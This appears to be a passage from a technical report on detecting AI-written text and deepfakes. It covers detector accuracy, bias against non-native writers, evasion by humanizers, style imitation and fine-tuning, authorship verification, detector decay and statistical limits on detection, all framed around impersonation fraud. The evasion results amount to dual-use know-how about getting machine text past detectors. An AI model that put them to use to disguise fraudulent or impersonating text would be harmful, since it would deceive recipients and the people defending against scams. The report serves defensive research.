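Commercial detectors differ a lot, so results for one are a poor guide to another. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested seven detectors on text from eight families of models. Pangram was 98.2% accurate, GPTZero 90.9% and Originality.ai 89.7%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 real newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had flagged. The two disagreed on 118 articles.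 Pangram labelled 108 of these AI and GPTZero labelled them human, and nobody knows for certain which was right.

### Short messages

A payment request or a phishing message may contain only a few dozen words. Jabarian and Imas's results for texts of different lengths are the best public guide to how much length affects detection. The ranges in the table cover the four language models.

| Passages | GPTZero false alarms | GPTZero misses | Pangram false alarms | Pangram misses |
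|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts, about 970 words | 0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| News, about 460 words | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| Restaurant reviews under 50 words | 3.3% | 6.7–20.0% | 2.5% | 0–6.7% |

Pangram's error rates remain fairly low, but it raises false alarms far more often on the shortest reviews than on long passages. At a false alarm rate of 2%, a company that receives 10,000 genuine short messages a day would see about 200 false alarms. Originality.ai refused to score some of the passages under 50 words. The four detectors that Gehring and Paaßen tested also performed worse as the researchers cut essays to 50 words.

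These figures probably somewhat overstate how well detectors would work against fraud. The thresholds in the upper rows suit each kind of writing in the test data, and the short passages are mostly reviews and blog posts, where people write more freely than they do at work. A message like "Please send the payment today" contains very little that a detector could use to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

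Email filters instead look for signs of a scam, whoever wrote the message, but AI writing affects them too. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, scores filters on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SecureNet, the filter that did best on human-written phishing, scored 0.78 on those messages and 0.53 on phishing written by language models. The AI-written messages largely lacked the features that set human scams apart from ordinary mail.

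### Rewriting and imitation

Some companies sell "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put every AI passage through one of them. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and missed a few more of the short ones.

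Pangram's result seems to come from training on such text. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* gives older figures for a test on humanized writing. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 95.6% to 34.5%, and Binoculars' from 94.4% to 29.7%. Pangram's fell from 100% to 73.1%, but a version trained on humanized examples caught 93.7%, recovering most of the loss.

Other researchers found commercial detectors much easier to defeat. University of Florida (2026) describes a test on about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed, together with AI-written clones of each. A simple change to the language model left the detectors unable to tell the papers from the clones, according to FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026), an announcement from the university's cybersecurity institute. These results probably differ from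 Pangram's because the products and the kinds of disguise were different.

Impersonators have a reason to change an AI's style even if they know nothing about detectors, because they want to sound like a particular person. The research group Epoch AI tested how much this affects detection, using the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published writers. For each writer, three leading language models read five genuine passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain request a few words long.

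| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" (part human, part AI) as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rate for imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Even then, all three detectors missed far more imitations than plain AI texts. Pangram did worst on scientific writing by Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing 16 of 33 passages. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, as business correspondence does.

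AI text is much harder to detect when the model has been fine-tuned on one person's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models imitate award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Readers with graduate training in creative writing also found the fine-tuned imitations more faithful than those by human experts, choosing them about 74% of the time.

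That experiment used detectors from 2025, which may have improved since. It also relied on authors with whole books in print. Most people have published far less, so the result may not apply to an ordinary colleague's emails.

### Whose writing the detectors flag

Detectors mistake some people's writing for AI text more often than others'. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell (2026) retells in *Who Wrote This?*. Seven detectors scored 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. On average, they flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

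Most of this is due to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions, which are easy for a model to predict, and so do careful technical writers. Schnell contrasts this with a later study in which researchers built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Those detectors were nearly perfect and showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers. So the bias isn't inevitable, at least when developers can train on the population the detector will face.

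Newer detectors still react to style. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 documents from an academic editing service before and after professional editing. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, though the same person had written both. The shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven detectors.

Detectors also flag recent academic writing much more often than they flagged the web pages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some of those writers had surely used AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were false alarms.

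Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that the variety of human writing makes false alarms unavoidable, however good the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts, and one student in ten writes so much like an AI that no detector's flag rate on their work can differ by more than five percentage points from its rate on AI text (a total variation distance of 0.05, the quantity behind the general limit on detectors). The detector must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, which is at least 7.5% of all students' honest work.

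The same reasoning limits a university that wants to protect every student from false alarms. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of one, and the student writing closest to an AI's is five points away from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

The arithmetic is right, but Garland's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many people write that much like an AI. Pangram's record suggests that few published writers do. It flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages and caught every plainly prompted AI text, which would be very unlikely if a tenth of those writers wrote that much like an AI. Students answering a set question in a second language may overlap with AI much more. Shortening a text can't reduce the overlap, because a short text contains only part of the evidence in a long one. Garland's argument is therefore most worrying for brief, formulaic messages,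 which many fraudsters send.

Garland suggests building a profile of each student's writing from earlier work, so that the detector no longer has to allow for every way people write. This approach suits impersonation well, because a company often holds years of genuine emails from the executives whom fraudsters imitate.

### Checking a message against known writing

Authorship verification tests whether a disputed text fits others that a person is known to have written. Linguists used it in court cases long before language models appeared. Zeng and Nini tested six methods that work in different ways.

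N-gram tracing counts how many short sequences of characters in the disputed text also appear in the claimed author's known writing. The impostors method adds texts by other people and checks how often the disputed text matches the claimed author's writing more closely than theirs. LambdaG masks the words that carry the subject matter, because an impostor can easily write about the right project or client. It keeps grammatical words such as "of" and "which" and compares how probable the remaining pattern is for the claimed author and for people in general. The other three methods use neural networks. One of them, LUAR, turns each text into a list of numbers and is designed to give texts by the same author similar lists.

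These methods are less accurate than the best AI detectors even when people wrote all the text. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested LUAR on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The average distance between two reviews was 0.20 when the same person wrote both and 0.37 when different people did. The best cut-off was 0.26, and the AUROC was 0.96. Some people's reviews vary so much that they look like the work of different authors.

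Gupta and Ishihara then gave six language models a few reviews written by each of 100 people and asked for a new review in each person's style. An imitation counted as successful if it fell within the cut-off.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro did well largely by copying. With each of two prompts, it reused about 700 of the writers' sentences word for word, compared with 58 exact repeats between the writers' own reviews. It did this even when the prompt forbade it. A program that looks for recycled sentences would catch this easily. The models were also better at imitating people whose own reviews were very alike, and the researchers had chosen the 100 most consistent writers, so an average person would probably be harder to imitate.

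Zeng and Nini got similar results with an older model, GPT-4o, which imitated individual people's work emails, text messages and tweets. All six methods mostly rejected the imitations, and more elaborate instructions didn't reliably help the model. The results were least certain for the emails, and those from one method, AdHominem, were close to inconclusive throughout.

Some methods rejected the AI's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. LUAR's rejection rate on emails was 69% higher than its normal rate. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may be partly detecting AI, though nobody intended it to. If so, it could also reject an email that the real executive had drafted with a chatbot. Neither study tested that case, which will become more common as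 more people write with AI.

Both studies also tested only low-effort attackers. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues, in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. Verification therefore seems to stop casual impostors but not determined ones. The casual imitations were also long, with about 700 words in the reviews and about 500 in the disputed samples of tweets. A request for a bank transfer gives the verifier only a small fraction of that text.

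### Less evidence than a voice or a face

A voice detector can examine 64,000 numbers in four seconds of generated speech, all of them shaped by the generator. With a forty-word message, a text detector has only those forty words, and grammar or politeness largely determines many of them. At two to five bits a word, as in the invented example above, the message carries between 80 and 200 bits.

Text also isn't captured by a sensor, so it has no equivalent of the glare and moiré patterns that appear when someone holds a screen up to a camera. The characters in an email are the same whether a person typed them, a model generated them or a thief pasted them in. Any evidence about the device or account has to come from outside the text.

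Text is also easy to edit. A fraudster can replace a word in an AI's draft without leaving a mark, whereas the face-swapping programs of a few years ago often left visible edges. Two minutes of rewriting by hand can turn a machine-written message into a mixed one. Detectors and their makers' definitions are least reliable for mixed texts.

Replaying a cloned voice or posting a video online weakens the traces that detectors look for, but copying or forwarding an email changes none of its words, so all of the model's choices are still there to examine. This advantage helps explain why detectors do so well on 500-word passages, but a fraudster can give them little to work with by keeping the message short.

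## How fast detectors decay and how fast they can be repaired

Detectors of fake voices, faces and text all do worse on fakes unlike the ones they were trained on, but this doesn't show how quickly a working detector falls behind or how long its developers need to catch up. A few research teams have measured this by training detectors on fakes from one period and testing them on later fakes.

### Less than a year of new tools

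DeepSpeak is a collection of real and fake webcam videos that its makers update as new tools appear. They released the first version in August 2024 and generated the second in April 2025 with different tools and people. Each version includes about 200 people. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, an Alan Turing Institute paper, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of detector on each version and tested each detector on both. The detector uses one network to score single frames and another to analyze how the frames follow each other.

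| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 2024 version | 2025 version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2025 version | 2025 version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The detector trained on the 2024 version went from missing about one fake in 80 to missing more than one in three, while its false alarms hardly rose. Some of the loss comes from where the detector's threshold was set, since its AUROC was still 0.902.

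Better generators don't account for the whole drop. About half of the fakes in the 2025 version are talking avatars, and the 2024 version has none. Some of the 2025 fakes were also made with SimSwap, a face-swapping tool from 2020 that is older than the detector's training data. The newer detector flagged 24% of the genuine videos from 2024 as fake (last row of the table). Genuine webcam footage doesn't get harder to recognise with age, so some of the gap must come from how the two collections were filmed and processed. The ASVspoof 5 voice detectors similarly did worse on recordings from older contests.

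Detection scores have fallen more slowly on images that people posted online. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests existing detectors on some of the images from more than 150,000 X posts that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the detection score fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE and from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, while false alarms stayed steady. That is about one percentage point a month, compared with a loss of 35 points between two DeepSpeak versions eight months apart. The labels on the X images are imperfect because they came from keywords and a language model, but a manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels on images, so labeling errors could not produce a fall of 30 points.

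### Six hundred simulated histories

The most pessimistic estimate of decay comes from Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*. They ordered six datasets by release date, from 2018 to 2024, and simulated 80 months in which a detector keeps training on small batches, drawn mostly from the newest dataset available. They tested four small networks, chosen to run on a phone, and eight ways of updating them, for 618 configurations in all. After each new dataset, they measured the AUROC on all the datasets released so far and on all those still to come.

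Updating worked fairly well on datasets the detectors had already been trained on. The best configuration finished with an AUROC of 0.932 over the six datasets, compared with 0.960 for the same network trained on all of them at once, and the updates took about 155 times less computing time. On later datasets, however, the average AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.57 for every network and method, which is about as good as guessing.

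Fontana and colleagues then turned this into a formula. An AUROC of 0.5 is worth nothing, so they count only the margin above it. Let M be a detector's margin on the next generator to appear. They found that the margin on the one after that was, on average, 0.54 times as large, and they assume that it keeps shrinking by the same factor:

AUROC after k further steps = 0.5 + M × 0.54ᵏ

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the next generator, its margin M is 0.45. One step later the margin is 0.45 × 0.54 = 0.243, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74. The margin falls to 0.131 (AUROC 0.63) after two steps and 0.071 (AUROC 0.57) after three.

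The best result on a next dataset among all 618 simulated configurations was 0.594, far below the starting point of 0.95. Putting its margin of 0.094 above 0.5 into the formula gives 0.515 after three steps, the figure Fontana and colleagues report. The calculation from 0.95 therefore applies a decay factor measured on very weak detectors to a strong one, and nobody has shown that strong detectors decay in the same proportion.

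The factor is also unreliable because it averages ratios between small margins above chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.52 on one dataset to 0.51 on the next has a ratio of 0.5, and one that rises from 0.51 to 0.53 has a ratio of 3, though both stay close to guessing. The DeepSpeak detector kept about 81% of its margin when it moved from familiar fakes to the 2025 version, which isn't quite the same quantity but is well above 54%.

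The bigger problem is that each "generator step" is really a change of dataset. The first four collections consist mostly of faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain general pictures of scenes and objects. No configuration got above 0.594 on any next dataset, including the step from COCOFake to CIFAKE, even though both include fakes made with Stable Diffusion 1.4. This weakens Fontana and colleagues' conclusion that every generator leaves its own signature, which doesn't transfer to others, because two collections that share a generator should have been the easy case. More likely, these small networks learned what each collection looked like, so the near-chance results reflect differences between the collections more than differences between generators.

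### New date or new kind

If detection depended mainly on a generator's release date, a detector should do steadily worse on each year's fakes. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) allows a rough check, because its tables include the scores that a detector trained on face swaps gave to fakes from 21 generators released from 2016 to 2024.

| Kind of fake | Generators | Release years | AUROC range | Average AUROC |
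|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 6 | 2016–2023 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.91 |
| Face reenactment, including lip-sync | 6 | 2019–2023 | 0.43–0.82 | 0.64 |
| Entirely generated face | 9 | 2020–2024 | 0.43–0.77 | 0.63 |

The detector did about as well on three face-swap tools from 2023 as on three from 2016 to 2020. It did worse than guessing on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync tool from 2019. Across all 21 generators, newer ones were somewhat harder to detect. The correlation between date and AUROC was −0.30, but with so few generators, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

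Biswas's own finding about dates concerns only whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities. If they can, about 90% of the clips that score 0.9 should be fake. The scores were further from this ideal for newer generators, but the link to release date vanished once Biswas accounted for how well the detector could separate each generator's fakes from genuine faces. Newer generators may still be harder to detect, though the table suggests that a generator's kind matters more than its year.

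A similar pattern appears with generated images of all kinds. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) orders 36 image generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and divides them into nine groups of four. A developer trains a detector on the first group and tests it on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. Splitting by date is closer to how detectors are used than holding out generators at random, because a random split lets the detector train on generators newer than those it is tested on.

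Detector performance in this test fell noticeably twice rather than declining steadily. The smaller drop came with a group of generators from late 2021 that included early diffusion models, and the larger one came when detectors trained on generators up to mid-2022 were first tested on Stable Diffusion. Once the training data included the new family, detectors performed much better on its later members.

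The company BitMind found one such gap in its own image detector. Across 21 modern generators, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.999 for 18 and 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Most current generators build a compressed version of a picture and then decode it to full size, but Hourglass works on the pixels directly. BitMind's researchers suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step. They add that this doesn't fully explain the result, since the detector had no trouble with some other generators that lack the step.

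Detector decay is hard to express as a monthly rate because a detector can go a year without losing much accuracy, then lose a lot in a week when a different kind of generator becomes popular.

### Training on more generators

Developers can try to prepare a detector for future generators by training it on a wider range of existing ones. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) downloaded thousands of image generators from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and added others by hand, for a total of 4,803. Earlier collections had at most 140. Park and Owens trained detectors on images from different numbers of generators while keeping the total number of images fixed, so any gain had to come from the variety of generators.

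The detectors improved on every type of generator as the number of generators in the training data rose. The added generators were all latent diffusion models, many of them hobbyists' adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Yet the gain was largest on types that these detectors had not trained on, such as pixel-based diffusion models and the older GANs (generative adversarial networks). Hobbyists resized or compressed images in slightly different ways, which probably stopped the detectors from relying on the effects of any one way. Park and Owens also found that extra images from the same generator soon stop helping, so they took only about 400 from most generators.

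Better training on the same data also helps. In their later work on design choices, Pellegrini and colleagues used the AI-GenBench date splits and got an average AUROC of 0.993 on generators the detector had trained on and 0.946 on the next four released. When they trained for four passes through the data instead of one and compressed the training images repeatedly, as social media sites do, the AUROC on the next four rose to 0.974, halving the gap to a perfect score.

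*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes FOX, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.961 on 33 image generators and 0.934 on the 14 released since December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. RINE and B-Free, the two detectors whose performance had fallen so much on images from X, had AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.888 on those 14 after being retrained on the same data as FOX. The comparison is loose because this test and the one on X used different images and measures, but it also suggests that much of the loss on X came from old training data rather than outdated designs.

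### A detector that keeps being updated

BitMind's product is the best-documented example of a detector that is kept up to date. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes how the company runs an open competition that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants run generators and earn more when their fakes fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round takes the whole reward. BitMind builds its commercial detector from the winning entries and the fakes from the competition. New generators can enter the competition within hours of release because participants have a financial reason to use them.

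Miyachi and Uys tested three dated versions of the image detector and three of the video detector on the same recent fakes and matching genuine material. The video test included fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6.

| Version | Images (AUROC) | Video (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version had not trained on fakes from these generators. The later versions had trained on other output from the same families, but not on the test items. So the first row shows how BitMind's detector did on unfamiliar generators, and the other two show that it closed much of the gap, but not all of it, in five months. Most of the gain on images came in the first two months. The versions differ in design as well as training data, and BitMind was testing its own product.

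In a second test, Miyachi and Uys froze the April 2026 detectors and ran them on fakes that competitors made in late June and early July, more than two months later. The image detector caught 92.3% of 16,068 fakes and the video detector caught 80.0% of 17,039. Neither rate fell much over the three weeks of the test, and the video rate rose slightly. These fakes were difficult, since the competitors earned money for fooling detectors. But the test included no genuine material, so it didn't measure false alarms. On the real-world videos of Deepfake-Eval-2024, at the same threshold, the video detector caught only 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips.

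### What a repair involves

A developer first has to notice that the detector is failing, which is hard because nobody labels the fakes that get through. Biswas found that when a detector can't handle a generator, more of its scores tend to fall near the middle of the scale. For one detector, the average uncertainty over a batch of inputs almost perfectly separated the 14 generators on which the scores had become unreliable from the other seven, with an AUROC of 0.99. The signal was much weaker on a second network. The method also needs a large batch of inputs from the same generator, which a social media platform might have but a company that receives a single fake call will not.

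The developer then has to collect examples. Richings and colleagues retrained their detector on different shares of the 2025 DeepSpeak data and needed videos of about 100 people to get the best results. At the dataset's average of 36 fakes per person, that is roughly 3,600 fakes, plus the genuine videos. With that much data, training from a general image network worked better than fine-tuning the 2024 detector, which was particularly slow to learn to recognise avatars. Fine-tuning worked better when the data covered far fewer people, though the results were not as good as with 100.

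If anyone can download the generator, a detector developer can make 3,600 fakes in a few days. For private generators, Richings and colleagues expect collecting the fakes to be the bottleneck.

Training takes little time by comparison. The most demanding detector in AI-GenBench completed all nine training stages in 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. Commercial detectors are larger, but their makers have more hardware. Retraining on every past generator at each update takes more and more computing, however. Pellegrini and colleagues tested a method that uses all the new images and an ever smaller sample from each older generator. Averaged over the benchmark, it needed 43% of the computing of full retraining, and it lowered the AUROC on the next generators by 0.009. Training only on the newest images took even less computing but made detectors worse on familiar generators. For the largest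 network, the AUROC on those generators fell from 0.993 to 0.962, compared with 0.987 for the method that kept a sample.

If a detector still separates fakes from genuine faces well and only its scores have shifted, it is easier to repair. Biswas found that about 100 labelled frames from a new generator were enough to turn a detector's scores back into reasonable probabilities. This repair doesn't help a detector catch more fakes if it can barely tell them from genuine faces.

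### A model of the repair lag

Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate of how well a maintained detector does over time: the catch rate on known generators, the catch rate on new ones, the time between new generators, and the time a repair takes. Suppose that all attackers switch to each new generator on the day it comes out. The detector then works at its lower catch rate until the repair arrives and at its higher one until the next generator appears. As long as the repair takes less time than the gap between generators, the average is:

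average catch rate = known rate − (known rate − new rate) × repair time ÷ time between generators

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because its inputs come from different detectors and different kinds of fake. DeepSpeak suggests a catch rate of 99% on known fakes and 64% on new ones. The 36 generators in AI-GenBench appeared over 89 months, or one every two and a half months. If a repair takes two months, the detector is out of date four fifths of the time, and its average catch rate is 99 − 35 × 0.8 = 71%. If it takes two weeks, the detector is out of date less than a fifth of the time, and the average is about 93%.

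The table adds two variations. In one, a broader detector catches 80% of fakes from new generators, roughly the share BitMind's frozen video detector caught. In the other, a generator different enough to matter arrives only every six months.

| Catch rate on new generators | Time between generators | Average with a two-month repair | Average with a two-week repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 2.5 months | 71% | 93% |
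| 64% | 6 months | 87% | 96% |
| 80% | 2.5 months | 84% | 96% |
| 80% | 6 months | 93% | 98% |

In the first row, the quicker repair cuts the share of fakes that get through from 29% to 7%. Keeping the two-month repair but broadening the training data cuts it only to 16%. Repair speed matters most when new generators appear quickly. If a repair takes longer than the gap between generators, the detector never catches up and its average detection rate stays at the lower level. The BitMind versions that Miyachi and Uys tested were two to three months apart, so two months is realistic for a company that works hard at this, though it may also release updates in between. Two weeks is probably achievable only for public generators.

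The model is too pessimistic in one respect, since attackers don't all switch to a new generator on the first day, and many keep using old tools that still work on their victims. It is also optimistic, because it assumes that every repair restores the full 99%, whereas BitMind's detectors were still below that after five months, and it leaves out false alarms.

An average also treats attacks as evenly spread over time. A fraudster planning one large theft can wait for a new generator and use it in its first week, when the detector catches 64% of fakes instead of 93%.

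## The statistical limit on any detector

Repairing a detector quickly only helps if the new fakes differ from genuine material in some way that the detector can learn. If a generator produced every possible message, voice clip or video with exactly the same probability as the real person, any detector could only guess. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sources differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never produce the same thing. It limits the accuracy of every detector, whatever its design or training data.

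### A two-outcome example

Suppose a finance director signs off every email with either "Thanks" or "Regards", and a fraudster's language model uses the same two sign-offs in slightly different proportions.

| Sign-off | Director | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Regards | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of outcomes, which here is 0.1. When there are many outcomes, one can add up the absolute differences and halve the total, which here gives (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.1. The same definition applies to real emails, where the outcomes are all the texts anyone could write, and to voices, where they are all possible recordings.

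A detector that looks only at the sign-off does best by flagging emails signed "Thanks". It then catches 55% of the model's emails and wrongly flags 45% of the director's, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it flagged every email, both rates would be 100% and the gap would disappear.

The same reasoning covers any detector. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of possible inputs and passes the rest. The catch rate and the false alarm rate are the probabilities that the fake source and the genuine source give to the flagged set. TV is the largest gap that any set can have, so:

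catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV

### The ceiling on AUROC

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps this curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it hits the top of the square. The part of the square above the line is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides each measure 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Therefore:

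AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this bound for detectors of AI-written text. The table gives the bound for several distances, along with two other limits that follow from the first inequality.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible equal error rate | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms |
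|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 10% | 81% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 5.5% | 90% |

At a TV of 0.5, no detector can catch more than 51% of fakes while flagging 1% of genuine inputs, even with an AUROC of 0.875. Catching 90% at that false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the distributions of genuine and fake inputs can overlap by at most 11%.

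Even the best possible detector may not reach these limits. It calculates how probable an input is under each source and flags the input if the ratio is high enough. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved that this detector achieves the full gap of TV at one threshold. They also treat the AUROC formula as exact for this detector, but the formula can overstate its performance. In the sign-off example, the formula allows an AUROC of 0.595, but the best possible is 0.55.

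### The argument from better generators

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as language models improve. A more capable model that imitates human writing should match it more closely, which should lower TV and therefore the limit on every detector's performance. The argument also covers impersonation, because the "human" source in the theorem can be a single person and the other source a model that an attacker has trained on that person's writing.

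They acknowledge that the fall in TV is an assumption. Nobody can compute TV directly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. They offer two experiments in support. In one, they invented a toy language in which every text is three symbols long, trained small neural networks on 20,000 examples, and calculated TV exactly. TV fell as the networks got bigger.

In the other experiment, the researchers compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label. The larger models' output was closer to the web text at every sequence length tested.

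The GPT-2 result is weak support because replacing a vocabulary of tens of thousands of items with five labels discards most of the information in a text. TV between the labelled versions can't exceed TV between the originals, so a larger GPT-2 might match the labels better while its word choices remained easy to recognise.

### The reply: evidence adds up

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that it applies to one sample at a time. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. As long as TV for a single post is above zero, TV for the whole collection gets closer to 1 with every independent post, and the overlap shrinks exponentially.

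An inequality in Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, gives a guaranteed minimum for n independent samples:

TV of the collection ≥ 1 − exp(−n·TV²/2)

If TV for one email is 0.1, then TV²/2 is 0.005, and each further email multiplies the upper bound on the overlap by about 0.995. The bound falls to 0.11, which guarantees a TV of at least 0.89, after ln(1/0.11) ÷ 0.005, or about 440 emails. The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues uses a slightly looser inequality, which gives about 580.

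With 440 emails, some threshold is guaranteed to bring the false alarm rate and the miss rate to a combined 11% or less. In the sign-off example, a detector could do better than this by counting how many emails end in "Thanks". The table shows how well this works, assuming that one person or one model wrote all the emails.

| Emails | TV of the collection | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
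| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 440 | 0.96 | 97% |

The number of samples needed also depends on the kind of difference behind the TV. Suppose the model signs off exactly as the director does, but one email in ten contains a phrase the director would never use. TV is again 0.1, but now a single sighting of the phrase identifies the impostor. The chance that 22 emails all lack it is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so 22 emails are enough to catch 90% of impostors with no false alarms. The sign-off detector needs about 320 to catch 90% at a 1% false alarm rate. Avital and colleagues give a formula that counts these two kinds of difference separately, because rare strong clues add up much faster than faint shifts in habit. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, notes that TV for a collection can't exceed the sum of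 the TVs of its parts. At 0.1 per email, it therefore takes at least nine emails to reach the 0.89 needed to catch 90% at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Why one long message is not many samples

A 40-sentence message supplies less evidence than 40 independent samples would, because its sentences share a subject, a purpose and a tone. If the first sentence politely asks for an urgent payment, the next few will probably also be polite and about the payment, whoever is writing. The second sentence therefore gives a detector less new evidence than the first. In the extreme case, a fraudster who sends the same template 440 times has supplied one sample.

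Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to texts whose sentences depend on one another. They divide a text into topics and give each topic a dependence strength, which is 0 when its sentences are independent and 1 when the earlier sentences fully determine what to expect from the next. The number of sentences needed for detection rises with this strength. For a message about a single topic, the proof gives no guarantee once the strength exceeds about half of TV. At a TV of 0.1, that threshold is 0.05, a very mild dependence. Making the message longer doesn't restore the guarantee, though a long message could still be easy to detect.

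In practice, longer texts do make detection easier. In the same paper's tests on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, existing detectors' AUROC rose from about 0.5 on very short passages to about 0.9 on long ones. Giving a simple classifier two independent texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested whether more text also makes a determined imitator easier to detect. They trained a model to rewrite machine text in a particular person's style, using 16 samples of that person's writing, while avoiding detection. On a single Reddit comment, none of their nine detectors could reliably tell the imitation from human writing. When they averaged each detector's scores over more comments, they needed about 50 to detect the imitations. On blog posts, which were less like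 the model's training data, five posts were enough.

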